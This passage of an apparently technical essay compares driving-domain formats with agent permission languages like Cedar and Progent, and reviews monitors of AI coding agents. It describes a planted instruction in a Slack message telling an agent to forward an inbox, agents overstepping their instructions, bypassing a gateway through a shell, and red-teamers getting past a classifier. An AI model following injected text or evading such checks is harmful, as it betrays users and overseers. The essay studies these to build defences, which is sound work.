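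The released version kept the rules for including and excluding conditions, the reliance on taxonomies, and the OpenSCENARIO notation. It seems to have kept units too, since Cognisarc's *Welcome to the OpenODD DSL Documentation* describes an editor that follows the standard and lets users define quantities with units. *Define an ODD Module*, a guide to the same editor, explains how to create modules that include or exclude conditions, join the conditions with AND or OR, and nest modules. These guides don't use the keywords SUITABLE and UNSUITABLE. Neither they nor ASAM's summary of the standard mentions a setting for restrictive or permissive mode, so anyone who receives an OpenODD file should check how their software treats conditions the file omits.

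Software can also change a domain while converting it. Cognisarc's editor lets users mark a single condition as inactive, but according to *YAML Generation in OpenODD DSL*, the exported file still includes it if its module is active. A user who switched off a line that allows fog could therefore export a domain that still allows it.

### Checking a parking space with logic

YAML only stores a domain. To check a situation against it, a program needs the domain in a logical form, and Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, present a tool that makes the conversion. Their main example is a parking assistant. With shorter names, its domain looks like this:

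```
supported:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    length: > 12 m
    is_curve: true

unsupported:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    surface: [puddle, snow]
    location: [shoulder, own_lane]

parking:
  INCLUDE_AND: [supported]
  EXCLUDE_OR: [unsupported]
```

The assistant supports spaces that are longer than 12 m and on a curve. It doesn't support a space with a puddle or snow if the space is also on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's own lane. Snow alone is acceptable, and so is the shoulder alone, so this is a conditional limit. VeriODD turns the domain into a formula:

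parking = (length > 12 and curve) and not ((puddle or snow) and (shoulder or own lane))

Suppose the vehicle finds a snow-covered space on the shoulder, 13 m long and on a curve. The part before "not" is true, because 13 is more than 12 and the space is on a curve. The part after "not" is also true, because the space has snow and is on the shoulder, so its negation is false. The whole formula is therefore false, and the space is outside the domain.

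VeriODD passes this work to Z3, an SMT solver, which looks for values that make a set of statements true together or proves that none exist. VeriODD gives Z3 the four facts about the space and the statement that the space is inside the domain. No values satisfy all of them, so Z3 reports that they are unsatisfiable. An engineer can also leave out the facts and check whether any situation satisfies the domain. If none does, the ODD contradicts itself. ASAM's fog rule accidentally banned driving in heavy fog, but this check wouldn't have found the error because the vehicle could still drive in clear weather.

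The method can mislead when a fact is missing. If the camera can't identify the surface, the vehicle can supply only the other three facts. Z3 can then set the surface to dry asphalt, so it will report that the statements are satisfiable. This means only that the space could be inside the domain. To prove that it is inside, the engineer has to ask Z3 whether the space could be outside and get the answer no.

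The translation also drops the unit. The YAML file has "12 m", but the formula contains only 12, and the example situation gives the length as 13 without a unit. A sensor reading of 13 feet, or about 4 m, would pass.

Rafie and colleagues wrote 145 unit tests that compare the tool's translations with the expected output. Such tests catch accidental changes to the software, but they can't reveal a missing unit if the expected output lacks it too. The researchers also checked between 10 and 5,000 situations against one domain with six variables and another with 1,000. Running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations, even though the tool started a new solver for each one.

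VeriODD also worked on confidential material from a carmaker, but it doesn't yet fully follow the YAML format in OpenODD 1.0.0. An ordinary YAML reader would reject the line with "> 12 m", because an unquoted ">" at the start of a value has a different meaning in YAML. VeriODD accepts the line because it has its own parser. Two tools described as using YAML may therefore be unable to exchange files.

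### Cedar and Rego

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. When somebody tries to do something in an application, the application sends a request to Cedar's evaluator, which returns "allow" or "deny". As Cedar's documentation explains, a policy can refer to four things:

- the principal, which is the person or program making the request
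- the action, such as viewing or refunding
- the resource, which is the thing they want to act on
- the context, which is any other relevant information, such as an amount of money

In an example from AWS, a policy lets Jane's friends view the photos in her trip album. The evaluator allows a request from Alice, who is Jane's friend, and denies one from John, who isn't her friend and has no access under any other policy.

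Cedar denies any request that no policy permits, and "forbid" overrides "permit" when both apply. The order of the policies doesn't matter, and no policy refers to another. Adding a "permit" can therefore only extend what people may do, and adding a "forbid" can only reduce it.

Exceptions to a "forbid" rule are easy to misread, however. "Forbid refunds unless a manager has approved them" only exempts approved refunds from the ban, so the shop still needs a separate "permit" rule to allow them.

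AWS's *Cedar overview* also lists analysis by automated reasoning among the language's features. Automated reasoning can prove a statement about every possible request, while a test covers only the requests it tries. For example, a shop could ask for a proof that no request from its refund agent can change the shop's bank account. The proof covers only the policies, so it wouldn't help if the agent could reach the account settings in some other way.

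Rego, the language of the open-source project Open Policy Agent, is more flexible. A Rego policy is a query over structured data and can return any value, such as a list of reasons for refusing a request. Policy authors who want unmatched requests refused must write that default themselves. This flexibility helps with complicated rules but probably makes general proofs harder.

AWS has since applied Cedar to agents through a feature called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. It released a preview on 2 December 2025, described in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025), and made the feature generally available on 3 March 2026. The agent's tool calls go through a gateway, which checks each one against the policies before it reaches the tool. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026),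 the check runs outside the agent's code, so a security team can change the rules without modifying the agent. In June 2026, AWS connected the feature to Guardrails, its filters for unwanted content, as reported in Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026).

Staff can write a rule in English, and AWS's software converts it into Cedar. They still need to check the result, because the conversion can change the meaning of even a short rule. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example rule that allows only a user called John to make refunds, and only of "$500 or less". The Cedar code beside it requires the amount to be less than 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The code also doesn't specify a currency, so if the refund tool handled euros too, the same rule would allow a refund of €499.

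### Languages made for agents

General policy languages rely on someone knowing in advance what each user needs, but an agent that does many kinds of work may discover what it needs only after it has started. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose policy changes during the task.

A Progent policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, meaning the details the model fills in when it calls a tool. Each rule allows or forbids certain calls, and the system blocks any call that no rule matches. In the main example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The policy then changes as follows:

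1. At the start, the agent may only search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted on the chat service Slack. A language model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. This extends the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent finds out that the user's Slack name is "alice". The language model proposes allowing posts to "alice" only. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
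4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If this deceives the language model, it may propose adding the tool that sends email. That would extend the policy again, so somebody can refuse it.

An SMT solver, the kind of program VeriODD uses, checks whether each change extends or narrows the policy. The language model can therefore propose any change, but it can't extend the agent's permissions by itself.

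Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks in which attackers try to take over agents. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, 70.3% succeeded without it and 3.9% with it. The agents remained about as good at their ordinary tasks. Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval, few enough that a person might actually read the requests.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent checks only tool calls, so it does nothing about harmful text in an agent's answers. The refund agent could stay within every payment limit and still write to a customer promising £500. The same paper warns that hostile text in a tool's output could lead to looser rules. Progent's approval step prevents this only if the approver refuses the bad changes, and users can remove that protection by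 setting it to approve every change automatically.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives rule writers more options than "allow" and "deny". Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The user has a son called Bob but may also have a new colleague with that name. The rule is triggered by a transfer of money, checks whether the recipient is outside the family, and if so has the agent ask the user. Other responses are to stop the agent, run a chosen action, or have the model examine its own plan.

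AgentSpec also works for vehicles. Its driving triggers include rain starting and the vehicle entering a roundabout or detecting a pedestrian, and a rule might also check whether an obstacle is within a certain distance. Many of these conditions would be attributes in an ODD, but AgentSpec uses them to decide when a rule applies, not whether the vehicle should be driving at all.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three collections of dangerous tasks. With handwritten rules, it stopped more than 90% of unsafe actions by agents that run code. It also stopped all hazardous actions in ten categories by simulated household robots, and it prevented every violation in a set of scenarios where automated vehicles had broken traffic laws. The checks took milliseconds.

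AgentSpec also reports results for rules written by OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. For robots, 95.56% of the actions these rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules found only 70.96% of the hazards. They identified 87.26% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. A newer model would probably do better. But the missed hazards matter because an AgentSpec rule acts only when its trigger and check both match. If no rule matches, the action goes ahead. Progent has the opposite default and blocks any tool call that no rule matches.

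### The refund rule in both kinds of language

The shop wants its agent to refund up to £20, or up to £100 if the fraud check has cleared the request. The agent shouldn't refund anything that the fraud check has flagged as suspicious. In YAML, in the style of OpenODD, the rule might look like this:

```yaml
cleared_refund:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    amount: "<= 100 GBP"
    fraud_check: cleared

small_refund:
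  INCLUDE_AND:
    amount: "<= 20 GBP"

flagged_refund:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    fraud_check: flagged

refund_conditions:
  INCLUDE_OR: [cleared_refund, small_refund]
  EXCLUDE_OR: [flagged_refund]
```

In Cedar, it might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource in Orders::"our-shop"
) when {
  context.currency == "GBP" &&
  (context.pence <= 2000 ||
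   (context.pence <= 10000 &&
    context.fraud_check == "cleared"))
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) when { context.fraud_check == "flagged" };
```

The harness has to supply the fraud check's result with every request, or "unavailable" if the service is down. Both versions then give the answer the shop wants for the £38 kettle. If the fraud check has cleared the refund, the YAML version puts it inside the domain and the Cedar version allows it. If the service is down, the YAML version puts the refund outside the domain and Cedar's evaluator denies it. Neither version sends the customer's request to a member of staff, so the harness has to do that.

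The YAML and Cedar versions give different results when another program makes the request. Suppose the stock-taking program tries to refund the kettle after the fraud check has cleared it. The YAML version still puts the refund inside the domain, because it describes only the circumstances. Cedar's evaluator denies the request, because the policy permits only the refund agent.

### Classifying a situation and deciding a request

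An ODD classifies a situation and a Cedar policy decides a request, but the same kind of logic works for both, because each assigns yes or no to a set of values. The YAML version above treats the refund's amount as part of the situation, and VeriODD and Progent rely on the same kind of solver. ODDs and Cedar policies differ in when somebody checks the rule and what follows from the answer.

If fog rolls in while a vehicle is on the motorway, the vehicle leaves its domain immediately, even if it keeps driving as before. A policy evaluator, by contrast, acts only when it receives a request, so if the fraud check goes down while the refund agent is reading an email, the evaluator can't respond until the agent requests a refund. This is usually soon enough for the shop, because reading the email doesn't cost any money.

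When the evaluator denies a refund, the money stays where it was, but a vehicle that has left its domain is still moving. The vehicle therefore needs a fallback in addition to the ODD, which doesn't specify one.

A positive result also means different things for an ODD and a Cedar policy. A situation inside the ODD is one that the designers meant the system to handle, but this doesn't authorise any particular manoeuvre, whereas a Cedar "allow" authorises an action whether or not it has been tested. The shop could use both. Its harness could first check the situation against the tested conditions, such as emails in English, and add the result to the request as a field called "inside_domain". The Cedar policy could then permit a refund only if that field is true.

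Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, in *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road*, write traffic rules in the form "IF these conditions hold, you MUST do this", with exceptions after "UNLESS". The conditions use terms from ODD taxonomies, and the MUST clause describes behaviour. A refund rule for a software agent fits the same form: "IF the fraud check is unavailable, you MUST NOT refund more than £20 UNLESS a member of staff approves."

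Irvine and colleagues also allow rules that begin "you MUST be aware that", such as one about poor visibility when other vehicles are using fog lights. They point out that nobody can verify compliance with such rules. The shop's instructions to its agent may contain similar sentences, such as "be aware that some customers lie", which may help the model but which the shop can't translate into Cedar.

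### What policy languages could take from domain formats

Units are the easiest feature for a permission policy language to borrow. ASAM's concept paper requires a unit for every quantity except a plain ratio, and also lets the author of a definition declare a range of valid values. The Cedar version of the refund rule gets some of this protection, but only because the rule's author chose to name a field "pence". If a new version of the payments interface switched from pence to pounds, software could use a declared unit to compare the policy with the interface and report the mismatch.

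A format can also force an ODD's author to make a choice. In the template by Skoglund and colleagues, most entries have a default value, but the side of the road that traffic drives on has none, so the author must fill it in to finish the ODD. A policy template for agents could likewise leave currency without a default.

Comparing domains would help people review changes to permissions. ASAM's concept paper includes the difference between two ODDs, meaning the situations that are in one but not the other. One of its intended users is a data scientist who has two versions of an ODD and needs to know which test scenarios the new one adds or removes. A manager reviewing a new version of an agent's policy needs similar information.

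Suppose the shop's old policy allows refunds of up to £100, but only to the card that paid. A proposed policy allows refunds of up to £20 to any card. Subtracting the old policy from the new one leaves refunds of up to £20 to a different card, which is what a thief with a stolen email account would want. This new permission is easy to miss because the lower limit makes the proposal look stricter. A solver could give the manager a specific example, such as "£15 to a new card", which is easier to judge than two pages of code.

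Progent already makes this kind of comparison, but *Progent*'s short definition counts a policy as an extension only if it allows a strictly larger set of calls, and treats everything else as a narrowing. The shop's proposal adds some refunds and removes others, so neither set contains the other, and the definition would treat the proposal as a narrowing even though it allows new calls. For the guarantee to hold, the system has to ask for approval whenever the new policy allows any call that the old one didn't.

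The comparison has to check which requests each policy allows, not just whether the two policies are similar. Christensen and colleagues argue that existing ways of representing ODDs can't establish whether two of them express the same problem. They define two ODDs as similar if they produce the same outputs, ignoring negligible sets of inputs. In their example, a triangle of points in two dimensions is similar to a line from 0 to 2, because adding the two coordinates of each point in the triangle also gives every number from 0 to 2. They acknowledge that the definition leaves out differences in meaning. Two refund policies could produce the same range of payments but send the money to different people, so checking for this kind of similarity wouldn't protect the shop.

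### What domain formats could take from policy languages

An ODD doesn't specify who is using the system. A robotaxi company might let trained test drivers take a vehicle out in light snow but not let it carry passengers then. The company can't express this rule by changing the ODD, because the vehicle's abilities don't depend on who is inside and each feature has only one ODD. It could express the rule in a policy that treats the user as the principal and the ODD's attributes as the context.

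Policy languages also make it clear where the check happens. An OpenODD file can describe a domain exactly without preventing anything, because another part of the vehicle has to read it and act on it. In AWS's system, the gateway is the enforcement point. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes it as intercepting all agent traffic that goes through the gateway. Other traffic is not covered, so an agent that can use a payments key from a shell can bypass the check.

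Switching on a motorway driving feature resembles a permission request. The driver is the principal, switching on is the action, the feature is the resource, and the current conditions are the context. A policy evaluator could decide this request, but the driver may then make no further request for an hour while the road and weather change, so the vehicle also has to keep checking the conditions.

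Agents make requests much more often, and checking each one can come close to continuous monitoring, except when a single call starts a lot of work. If the shop gave its agent a tool that makes 500 refunds in one batch, the gateway would check only once, before the first refund, and wouldn't stop the rest if a fraud check failed halfway through.

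## Whether the attributes can be measured while the system runs

A harness can apply a £100 refund limit only if it knows the amount of the refund, and a vehicle can avoid heavy rain only if something tells it how hard it is raining. An attribute has to meet three demands before software can enforce a limit on it:

- It needs a defined scale, such as millimetres of rain per hour.
- It needs a sharp boundary on that scale, so that two people with the same reading agree on whether it is inside.
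- It needs a sensor that can read the value where the system is, soon enough to act on it.

An attribute can easily meet one of these demands and fail another.

### Rain, wind and snow

PAS 1883 has a good scale for rainfall. Khastgir requires an ODD to give rainfall in mm/h and to state the time and area over which it is averaged. These details can change the result. If a shower drops 1 mm of rain in one minute and then stops, the rate is 60 mm/h averaged over that minute, which is violent rain on the optional scale, but only 1 mm/h averaged over an hour, which is light. The Capri trial's ODD allows rain up to 10 mm/h but gives neither an averaging time nor an area, so this shower could be inside or outside the domain.

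The area over which rainfall is measured matters because rainfall can vary over tens of metres. An ODD author may use the average from a rain gauge or from one square of a weather radar map, but the rain falling on the vehicle may be much heavier than either. Wind causes a similar problem because the named wind bands strictly refer to measurements made 10 m above open, flat ground, while a vehicle's own sensor would be much lower and possibly between buildings. Khastgir also recommends averaging wind speed over 2 to 10 minutes, which could hide a sudden change, so an ODD needs a separate limit for gusts.

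Snowfall also has numerical boundaries, but no sensor measures it, because the scale relies on a person judging visibility by eye. The observer must also be sure that snow alone is reducing visibility, so a mixture of snow and fog has no correct value. On a street where buildings block the view after 200 m, an observer would struggle to tell light snow from heavy snow. The scale also describes human eyesight, and a radar might work well in snow that obscures a camera's view.

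Other attributes are easier to measure. Khastgir suggests measuring fog by the distance over which the air reduces a standard lamp's beam to 5% of its original strength, which an instrument can determine. Day means more than 2,000 lux and night means less than 1 lux, and a light sensor can measure the light level almost instantly.

PAS 1883 requires the driving system to monitor the ODD's attributes while it drives, but does not cover the requirements for that monitoring. A developer knows that the vehicle must monitor rainfall, but not how accurately or how often. SAE's J3016 also assumes that Level 3 and Level 4 features can tell when they are leaving their domain. During a trial, PAS 1883 lets a safety operator or dispatcher do the monitoring. Someone in the Olympic Park could have judged the snow by eye, but a driverless service would need a sensor or a remote observer.

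*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which uses automated trucks driving between depots as its example, calls for the developer to support two separate claims. The first is that the truck classifies each attribute's value correctly, and the second is that it recognises when those values put it outside its domain. A truck with an accurate rain gauge could still misjudge whether it was inside its domain if the gauge reported one-minute averages and the limit was set for hourly averages.

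### Using a camera to read the taxonomy

Many attributes have no dedicated sensor. A camera may be the only practical way to detect a faded lane marking, for example, and training a separate detector for every attribute in a taxonomy would take enormous effort. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which accept both images and text, could recognise the attributes without special training. If they could, adding an attribute would require only a new description.

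The researchers chose 232 concepts, mostly road features, markings, signs and weather, and collected ten photographs of each. They left out moving objects, which existing detectors handle well. When they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a plain list of all 232 labels, it found the right one for 40% of the photographs. The best prompt raised this to 73%. It divided the labels among five "experts", such as one for weather and one for signs, and had each examine the visible evidence before answering. Some apparently sensible prompts lowered the score. Asking the model to check its own answers reduced it to 36%, and asking it to identify the type of road first reduced it to 22%, probably because early mistakes affected the later answers.

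With the best prompt, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 73%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 67% and the smaller Molmo-72B 45%. Scores were higher on Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street photographs with fewer and more familiar categories. GPT-4o found 92% of the objects there, and 82% of its detections were correct. Gemini found 98%, but only 71% of its detections were correct. False detections could make a vehicle stop unnecessarily, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

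Ünal and colleagues conclude that 73% is too low for a sensor on board a vehicle, but high enough to help people audit a route in advance. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better, but the test was also easier than driving, since each photograph showed its concept clearly and most were taken in daylight. Speed is another obstacle, because the best prompt needed five separate requests and more than 24,000 tokens (word fragments) of instructions for each photograph, and a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 14 m every second.

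### The domain that the machine responds to

Even measuring every attribute perfectly may not show whether the vehicle's software can cope. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, point out that people describe a domain in terms of roads, weather and road users, while a neural network receives arrays of numbers. The network may therefore work well within quite different boundaries from those in the ODD.

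In one example, an image-recognition program identified street art on a building as a bus. The weather and the road could have been well within a vehicle's ODD. Another example is the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an automated test vehicle repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. Conversely, fog that makes it hard for a human driver to see may not reduce the network's accuracy.

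Ryan and McDermid fear that a more detailed ODD would close a few gaps but create false confidence. They propose that engineers use the human description of the ODD to design the network, then examine the trained network to find the conditions in which it actually works, and monitor for departures from them. They don't know how feasible this is. Someone would have to translate the network's internal model into terms useful for safety analysis, and might have to repeat this after each round of training.

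*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which is about landing aircraft by camera, also finds that limits on the whole system don't always match the limits of the data. One reason is that engineers often choose machine learning because nobody can specify the domain fully. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a trained model as an approximation of the ODD that covers some parts poorly. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD. A European sign that was missing from the training data is inside it, but the car may still misread it. A monitor that checks only the written limits might detect the Chinese sign but not the European one.

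This is a good argument against relying on the written ODD alone, but people still need a description they can read. A city council can't decide whether to admit a vehicle from arrays of numbers. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) comes closest to meeting both needs. Its method learns the conditions in which an object detector works reliably and expresses them as a readable ODD, which can also serve as a monitor. The monitor would presumably still miss street art unless somebody had recorded it as one of the conditions.

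Christensen and colleagues instead derive the domain from recorded conditions, using the scores and threshold described earlier. They tested this method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domain was known. For the part that handles vertical manoeuvres, they used 622,110 recorded states. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. But it recognised only 59% of the conditions that belonged inside, and only 46% for horizontal manoeuvres, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the domain. A monitor built this way would therefore raise an alarm in many acceptable conditions.

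A graded score can warn operators before the system reaches the boundary. However, this domain is based on where the data are dense, so it includes dangerous conditions that appear often in the recordings. The method also doesn't examine how the network behaves, so it replaces the experts' description without addressing Ryan and McDermid's main point.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* adds the probability of each condition to the description of the domain. The probabilities are meant for choosing representative tests, not for monitoring. The paper's example is a program that correctly recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. Neither figure matches the program's accuracy in Germany, which would be 90.7% because there are about three dogs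 for every four cats. The frequency of each case matters even more for software agents, because the actions that a monitor has to catch are rare.

### What a harness can read exactly

Many of an agent's attributes are easier to measure than rain because they arrive as data. When the model requests a refund of £38, the request contains the tool's name and the amount, so the harness doesn't have to estimate them. Other attributes aren't recorded in a field, so the harness needs a classifier, a program that estimates which category something belongs to. The classifier is often another language model.

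| Attribute | How the harness gets the value | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Reads it from the request | A shell can do almost anything |
| Host (the address of another computer) | Reads it from the request | Strangers may write what is on an approved site |
| Amount | Reads it from the request | The figure may be in pence or pounds |
| Language | Classifier | An email may be half in Polish |
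| Subject matter | Classifier | A complaint may also ask for a refund |
| Trustworthiness | Classifier | A thief can write a convincing email |
| Intent | Classifier | The user's instructions may be vague |

Even if the harness reads a value exactly, that value may not be enough to determine what the shop cares about. For example, reading a refund amount as £38 doesn't establish that £38 is the right refund.

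The attributes in the lower half of the table can fail all three demands. Trustworthiness has no agreed scale, and two employees might set the threshold differently. Language is easier to measure, since software can usually identify it in a long email, but the shop still has to decide how to handle an email that switches languages halfway through. A classifier, unlike a rain sensor, also has to deal with people who deliberately try to mislead it. For example, a thief can keep rewording an email until it gets through.

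### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are outside its envelope. A monitor detects 95% of the actions outside and raises a false alarm on 1% of those inside. It detects 95 of the 100 actions outside and misses five, but it also raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or 8.7%, are correct.

In general, if a share p of actions is outside the envelope, the monitor detects a share d of them, and it raises false alarms on a share f of the rest, then:

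share of alarms that are right = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

When p is small, better detection barely increases the share of alarms that are right. If the monitor caught all 100 outside actions, that share would be just 9.1%. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise it to 49%. The share also depends on how the agent is used. With the original monitor, it would be 49% if 1,000 of the 100,000 actions were outside, as might happen during an attack.

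A monitor with a low figure can still be useful, since 95 bad actions might have cost the shop far more than 999 delays. But fewer than one in eleven alarms will be real, and employees who have to read them all may start to dismiss them without looking.

### What agent monitors achieve

Anthropic has published error rates for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which has two stages. A fast filter blocks anything doubtful, and a slower check then reconsiders only what the filter blocked. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Adding the slower check changes these rates to the 0.4% and 17% mentioned earlier. Because there were only 52 cases of overstepping, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

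In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this difficulty with 40 actions, each placed in two situations where it was permitted and two where it was forbidden. For instance, a refund might be permitted while a manager's authorisation is in force and forbidden after the manager withdraws it. Two of the eight reviewers, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged all 160 cases correctly. Nemotron let through 58 of the 80 forbidden actions, and Qwen3Guard, which screens for harmful content instead of checking permission, let through 72.

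The researchers also tested the models on 1,215 requests governed by formal policies, some of them written in Cedar. Qwen3.5-27B decided 99.1% correctly, wrongly approving one request and wrongly refusing ten. Safeguard, which had made no mistakes on the other test, wrongly refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests. Policy engines can decide these requests exactly, and the researchers used them to produce the correct answers, so there is little reason to ask a model when the facts are already in a form that an engine can read.

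The next table applies some of these rates to the earlier example, with 100 of 100,000 actions outside the envelope:

| Monitor | Caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Anthropic, fast filter only | 93 | 8,492 | 1.1% |
| Anthropic, both stages | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-27B on formal policies | Nearly 100 | 1,302 | 7% |

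A model that is right 99.1% of the time on a balanced test could therefore still be wrong in most of its refusals. These projections are rough because each rate comes from a particular set of cases and may differ for another agent.

The number of forbidden actions that a monitor stops can also be misleading. Jing and colleagues asked a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, for a detailed, structured answer, but it often replied in a form the software couldn't use, which blocked the action. In one run, the model let through no forbidden actions, but only 10 of the 80 permitted ones. When the researchers forced its answers into a fixed format, it let through 71 permitted actions and still no forbidden ones.

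OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that the reviewer rejected 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and approved 99.1% of a sample of real actions that users had approved. In a typical 10,000 actions within OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and the reviewer checked the other 720. It denied seven of them, or about 1%. That is close to the 0.9% it rejected in the user-approved sample, so many of the seven may be actions that a user would have allowed. Users often approve requests without reading them, however, so these denials aren't necessarily false alarms.

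Tests designed to find weaknesses produce worse figures. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment that placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 forbidden actions, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones. Because the experiment tested the classifier near an unclear boundary, these figures don't measure how often it fails in ordinary work.

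A monitor can also be accurate but too slow. OpenAI uses another monitor to review its own staff's coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it examined tens of millions of records in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them caused by deliberate tests. It flagged every incident that employees reported separately, although nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed. The monitor checks actions after the agent has taken them, which would be soon enough to find an email that the refund agent misread but too late to stop an irreversible payment.

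### Admitting only what software can read exactly

One way to avoid these errors is to leave out every attribute that needs a classifier. The envelope would then contain only values the harness can read directly, such as tools, hosts and amounts.

The shop could keep most of its original envelope under this proposal. The harness can check that the sender's address matches the order, that the refund is at most £100, and that the reply goes to the same address. The shop could replace "emails about orders", which describes a subject, with a requirement for a valid order number, but it would then need another way to handle emails without one. It would also lose the restriction to English, because checking the language needs a classifier.

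Coding agents do much worse. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and identified 870 security rules. Built-in controls could apply only 4.4% of these rules under the strictest matching standard and about 16% under the loosest. A developer can block the command in "do not run rails credentials", but no built-in control can apply "never commit secrets", because the controls match commands and file paths, not file contents. Another rule allowed a publishing command only during a release. The harness can identify the command exactly but can't detect whether a release is under way.

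These figures understate what exact checks could achieve, because Yan counted only controls that need no extra code. A team could, for example, write a scanner that looks for known types of password. But some rules would still depend on judgement, and they would matter even if the team left them out of the envelope.

Exact limits also cause interruptions. Without the reviewer, OpenAI's users would have had to approve all 720 actions that left the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues found that some users avoid such requests by allowing every command that starts with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program. In its documentation, OpenAI recommends much narrower rules, such as allowing only the command that runs a project's tests. Both rules are equally exact, so an attribute that is easy to read isn't necessarily a good limit.

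The proposal is too strict for the whole envelope, but it works well for the outer limits on what an agent can do. The harness can enforce those limits exactly and use a classifier only for the actions that remain doubtful, which also reduces false alarms. Suppose exact rules settle 92,800 of the 100,000 actions, the same proportion as stayed inside OpenAI's sandbox, and all 100 bad actions are among the other 7,200. The monitor from the worked example would still catch 95 of them but raise only 71 false alarms, so 57% of its alarms would be correct. In practice, the figure would probably be lower, because the remaining actions are harder to judge and some bad ones may stay inside the sandbox.

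The classifier should only be able to refuse an action or refer it to a person, never to extend the exact limits. Even with this restriction, it can block many permitted actions. When Jing and colleagues added Safeguard as a second reviewer after Qwen3.5-27B, it prevented the one wrong approval but refused 171 more permitted requests.

Replacing a judgement with a recorded fact often helps. After the safety company Apollo Research found ways past Anthropic's classifier, Anthropic gave the classifier more exact information, such as whether a code repository is public. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. Checking a refund against the manager's own record of approvals works the same way.

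No record shows whether the kettle arrived cracked. The shop could ask for a photograph, but a classifier or an employee would then have to judge it. For a £38 kettle, it may be cheaper to believe the customer and let the £100 limit cap the loss.

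## Tesla Autopilot and a domain that was declared but not enforced

Tesla told drivers which kind of road to use Autopilot on but did not enforce this limit, even though the cars could tell what kind of road they were on. The software let drivers switch Autopilot on almost anywhere with lane markings, and some of them died on roads where Tesla had advised against using it.

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Together they make a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road throughout.

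### Three fatal crashes

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and can recommend changes but cannot order them. Its first Autopilot case was a crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on US-27A, a divided four-lane highway, when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, and its driver died.

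In the owner's manual, Tesla described Autosteer as "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads". Vehicles join and leave a limited-access road only by ramps, so no traffic crosses it. US-27A is a highway, so a driver who had read only that sentence might have thought it suitable, even though side roads cross it. Another passage in the manual was clearer and specified highways with access "limited by entry and exit ramps".

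The NTSB calls written advice like this a soft constraint, and a limit that the software imposes a hard constraint. Autopilot had several hard constraints, including a seat belt requirement and a top speed that depended on the road. The software looked up each road on a digital map and classed it as "preferred" or "non-preferred". On State Road 24, an undivided road that the driver had used earlier in the trip, Autopilot allowed 5 mph above the speed limit. US-27A counted as preferred, so the car could have driven at up to 90 mph, 25 mph over the limit.

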